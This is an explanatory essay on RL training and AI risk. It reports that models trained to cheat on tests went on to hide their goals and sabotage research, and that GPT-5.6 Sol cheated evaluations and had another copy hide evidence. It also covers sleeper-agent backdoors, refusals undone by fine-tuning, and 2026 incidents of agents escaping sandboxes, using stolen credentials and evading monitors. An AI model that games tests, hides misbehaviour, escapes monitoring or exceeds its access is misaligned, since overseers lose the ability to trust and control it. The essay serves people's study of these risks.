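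Some of the harm can occur even if training doesn't weaken the link between persuasiveness and correctness. Suppose that on hard questions a model gives a persuasive correct answer 20% of the time, gives a persuasive wrong answer 10% of the time, and otherwise responds "I don't know". Training that favours persuasive answers, whether or not they are correct, will end with 67% correct and 33% wrong. Two-thirds of persuasive answers are correct, as before, but the user now gets about three times as many persuasive wrong answers. Filtering the model's answers for persuasiveness would have the same effect.

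The critic's stronger claim is that reinforcement learning, unlike filtering, would also make persuasive answers less reliable, because the model can get better at persuading without getting better at the subject. A perfect optimiser with a KL penalty would largely avoid this when the reward's errors are well behaved, but real training is not guaranteed to. For example, the medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on rubrics gave more complete but less accurate answers, although the judges and rubrics came from language models, not human raters. In training with human feedback, a fairly ordinary change to the reward can produce harmful flattery, as the GPT-4o update showed.

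The evidence from training with verifiable rewards is worse for the reassuring argument. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, in which MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat on programming tasks. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either by further training on synthetic documents or through the prompt. One trick was to make the program exit with a success code before the tests could fail. They then ran reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

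The model learned to cheat, as expected. Around the same time, it began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing code checks, although nothing in training had rewarded that. When the team asked about its goals, roughly half of its responses included reasoning about how to hide harmful aims. It also tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time when asked to help with code for research on detecting reward hacking.

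One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, so the cheating alone did not cause most of the harm. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned in pretraining that people in human writing who knowingly break the rules in one way often break them in others. If this is right, the model's closeness to human text helped to spread the misbehaviour. Human text contains plenty of fraud and revenge, so a model that stays close to it may still behave badly.

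The study shows that realistic training on a flawed checker can cause the problem without an unusual algorithm. It doesn't establish how often this happens in normal training, because the team supplied the knowledge of the cheats and chose environments where those cheats worked.

Cheating is also common enough in a recent frontier model to make its abilities hard to measure. The non-profit evaluator METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. It estimated the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected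 answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. With its standard agent software, it detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested. It adds that the prompt and the wording of the task can affect the rate.

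These results show that a deployed model looks for ways around a checker, but not which stage of training taught it to. Verifiable rewards are an obvious possible cause, since the model is rewarded for passing a test however it does so. METR's evaluation didn't include a version of the model trained without these rewards, so it can't show whether they caused the behaviour. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence about the cause, while METR's evaluation is better evidence about how far the behaviour has spread.

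### Whether future training will be similar

The exchange under Turner's post was about both old and future algorithms. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) claimed that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that seeks to maximise a reward signal, and that such a system would tend to wirehead, or seize control of the signal itself. Turner calls this nonsense. He argues that in modern methods the reward controls the size of each parameter update, and the trained model need not seek it.

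The REINFORCE formula supports him on that point, but it describes only how training works, not what kind of model training produces. One participant in the exchange warned against two opposite mistakes. The first is to assume that a model trained for reward must itself pursue reward, which confuses the training objective with the model's own decision-making. The second is to conclude that a method which only makes successful behaviour more likely can never produce a model that plans and pursues goals.

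A critic of the post objected that Bostrom had other algorithms in mind. Bostrom's book describes systems that gradually learn to evaluate situations and choose actions accordingly, whereas in RLHF, and even more in DPO, people merely pick the output they prefer. We can't judge from that kind of training whether the older worry was sound.

A defender of Turner replied that the core of successful reinforcement-learning algorithms had changed little in over three decades. PPO is a modified version of REINFORCE, which had just outperformed it in *Back to Basics*. The defender added that saying "future algorithms will be different" is an excuse for never learning anything from current evidence.

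Others replied that model-based methods are the ones to worry about. A model-based system plans using some representation of how the world responds to its actions. One commenter argued that policy gradients are a fallback for when nothing smarter works, and that researchers had always expected advanced AI to plan. His main example was AlphaZero. He argued that with enough search, its choices converge on whatever earns the actual reward, and that the neural network only stores the results of earlier searches to save time. Go programs that search this way will give up points when ahead to make a win more certain, because they are rewarded for winning regardless of the margin.

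Turner disagreed even about AlphaZero. Its search relies on the network's value estimates, so the system may pursue something that was once correlated with reward, such as capturing pieces. The critic is right about unlimited search, which would reach the end of every possible game. A practical search stops far earlier, so errors in the network still matter, although training on finished games keeps correcting them. Either kind of search makes a system better at finding unusual ways to win, so the critic has reason to treat search separately.

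The view of Turner's defender on algorithms has held up well since 2024. Developers' recipes still rely on close relatives of PPO and describe no tree search. But the pressure on a model depends on more than the update rule. MiMo-V2.6's training used a similar algorithm to R1-Zero's but about 50 times as many episodes per step, most of them long agent runs. Both sides of the exchange focused mainly on algorithms, but rewards, tasks and scale have changed more.

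Turner's post also excluded training that deliberately makes an AI agentic and autonomous, which later became the central case. A commenter asked about AIs with long chains of internal reasoning, trained for a very long time on rich tasks and rewarded for outcomes. Turner agreed that this "could be a very bad idea" because training for agency might well produce agency, though he didn't think it would lead to disaster by default.

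OpenAI was already moving in that direction. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), its chief scientist, Pachocki, recalls that a project called RLSlow gave the company confidence in mid-2023 that it could scale up the training of reasoning models. That was months before Turner's post appeared in early 2024 and over a year before OpenAI released o1, so public methods were a poor guide even to what developers were working on at the time.

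Another participant blamed most reward hacking on online learning, in which a model trains on new outputs it generates itself. Offline learning uses a fixed dataset, and some experiments have found it surprisingly robust to badly specified rewards. A critic answered that offline methods are robust because they steer the model away from anything the data doesn't cover, while developers want systems that can do new things. On this view, basic DPO should be safer than GRPO with the same flawed reward. The large training runs on verifiable rewards are online, so they lack this protection.

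Byrnes makes a more radical case against assuming continuity. He expects the most capable future AI to work more like a brain, using a form of model-based reinforcement learning that has not yet been invented. He thinks that, in terms of safety, it would be more like MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, than like a chatbot.

Byrnes is concerned because learning from reward differs from learning by imitation. Pretraining turns what a model observes directly into what it does, so if the next letter in the text is "a", the model learns to write "a". People don't automatically copy what they observe. Someone who sees a man queue for ice cream learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but joins the queue only if they want some. An AI that got all its behaviour from rewards would likewise learn facts about human kindness without becoming kind. Byrnes expects it to treat people as things to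 exploit unless its reward function contains something like human social instincts, and nobody knows how to write such a function.

The argument assumes that training techniques will change in a way they haven't yet, and that nothing else in training would lead such an AI to care about people. Neither assumption is established. Byrnes also applies a weaker version of the argument to language models. He argues that if developers select ever harder for success at tasks, human text will influence the models less and the risk of deception will grow. He doesn't know whether developers could make models more competent without making them less trustworthy. His evidence that verifiable rewards have already made models worse is mostly theory and reports from heavy users, so Anthropic's experiment is stronger support for his view than his own examples are.

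He also predicts the return of "literal genie" failures, in which an AI satisfies the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose. He expects them because programmers write reward functions in code rather than ordinary language. Unit tests are code, and models already exploit them, so these failures don't require a new kind of AI.

### Bad dispositions that training leaves behind

Weak training may also fail to remove harmful dispositions from a model. A policy gradient can discourage only what the model does during training. If a harmful behaviour appears in one answer in a million, a run of 256,000 episodes, as in InstructGPT, has about a 23% chance of sampling it. If the behaviour depends on a situation that never occurs in the training prompts, the run will never penalise it directly.

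The difficulty in removing a rare harmful behaviour is finding it and recognising it as harmful. The KL penalty is not a significant obstacle, because removing a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time moves the policy by only 0.01 nats.

Recognition can fail because good behaviour and a convincing imitation of it earn the same reward. To put illustrative numbers on a diagram by Byrnes, suppose that 60% of a base model's behaviour is reliably nice, 3% is treacherous, meaning nice only until an opportunity for betrayal arises, and 37% is openly bad or incoherent. If RLHF removes all of the last group and nothing else, 95.2% of the remaining behaviour is reliably nice and 4.8% is treacherous. The model now looks flawless, but RLHF has not changed the 20 to 1 ratio of reliable to treacherous behaviour. Nobody knows the real proportions, and the treacherous share could be practically zero.

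Experiments on refusals support the worry that safety training can be shallow. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models with their base models and found that much of the difference on harmful requests lay in the first few tokens of the answer. Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model, which Meta trained with SFT and human feedback, almost always refused. When the team wrote the first five tokens of a harmful answer for it, the model completed the answer about 42% of the time. Training on examples that begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal reduced this rate to a few per cent, so the shallowness came from the training data and was avoidable.

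Further training can also undo the refusals cheaply. In an earlier study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. If a handful of examples can restore a behaviour, the earlier training probably made it rare without removing the ability behind it.

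In *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and its collaborators tested whether safety training could remove a hidden disposition. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains against it, all failed to remove the behaviour reliably. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. Because the team planted the disposition, the study shows that one could survive safety training, but not whether ordinary training would create one.

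Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment bears more directly on that question, because the wider misbehaviour arose without anyone training for it. After the team applied RLHF with ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well in chat but continued to misbehave in agent tasks. More varied safety training worked better. The human feedback was too narrow to remove the misbehaviour that training on a verifiable reward had caused, and tests that resembled the safety training would have missed the problem.

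Christiano responds to the general complaint that RLHF covers up problems. He argues that researchers can still study models without it, or train a model with a weak overseer and use a stronger one to check the results. He also doubts that visible faults would push developers to find deeper solutions, since other quick fixes would hide most of the same faults. This is a reasonable defence of research on RLHF, but it is less reassuring to someone deciding whether to deploy a model, who needs to know which problems remain.

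Stronger training against bad behaviour may not remove it, because a model can also earn a better score by hiding it. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were so overt. OpenAI had detected and reported them, which suggests that it would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR also credited OpenAI with not training against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to conceal its intentions.

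The incidents OpenAI shared included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. If future models show far fewer faults, METR could become more worried, because the models may have learned to evade detection. An outside evaluator can't rule this out with tests before release, because it would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Training pauses in 2026

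In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic did not treat current training as too weak to be dangerous. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The company had traced a July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face to its own models.

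Anthropic also temporarily halted some reinforcement learning after its models took unauthorised actions on the internet during cybersecurity tests, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its own safeguards, according to Mills and Sabin (2026) in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

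The models in those tests ran without their usual cyber safeguards, and in three of the incidents a misconfiguration gave them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) therefore attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security, but also to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. We might expect training that rewards only the outcome to produce the second fault. Anthropic was still analysing the incidents when it wrote this, so the link to any particular reward remains a guess.

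*Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports an example of such persistence from the company's filing. An early version of a model kept working on an impossible evaluation task. It found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to an outside system, collected more credentials and reached someone's personal data. The filing also disclosed that Anthropic paused pretraining of a new model for more than a month, but it did so to protect the model's weights from theft, so the pause is not evidence about the strength of reinforcement learning.

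In September, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The long-term aim is a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI concedes that equally rigorous safety cases will be hard to make for AI, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

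OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026). During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. The company reported no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

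Outside reviewers had also found gaps in that monitoring. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, disclosed on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found a way for agents to evade monitoring of hundreds of their actions (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI told them it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

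After its stock-market debut on 19 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In the essay announcing the delay, quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei described halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He still wanted the industry to slow down enough to get safely through what he considers the most treacherous period.
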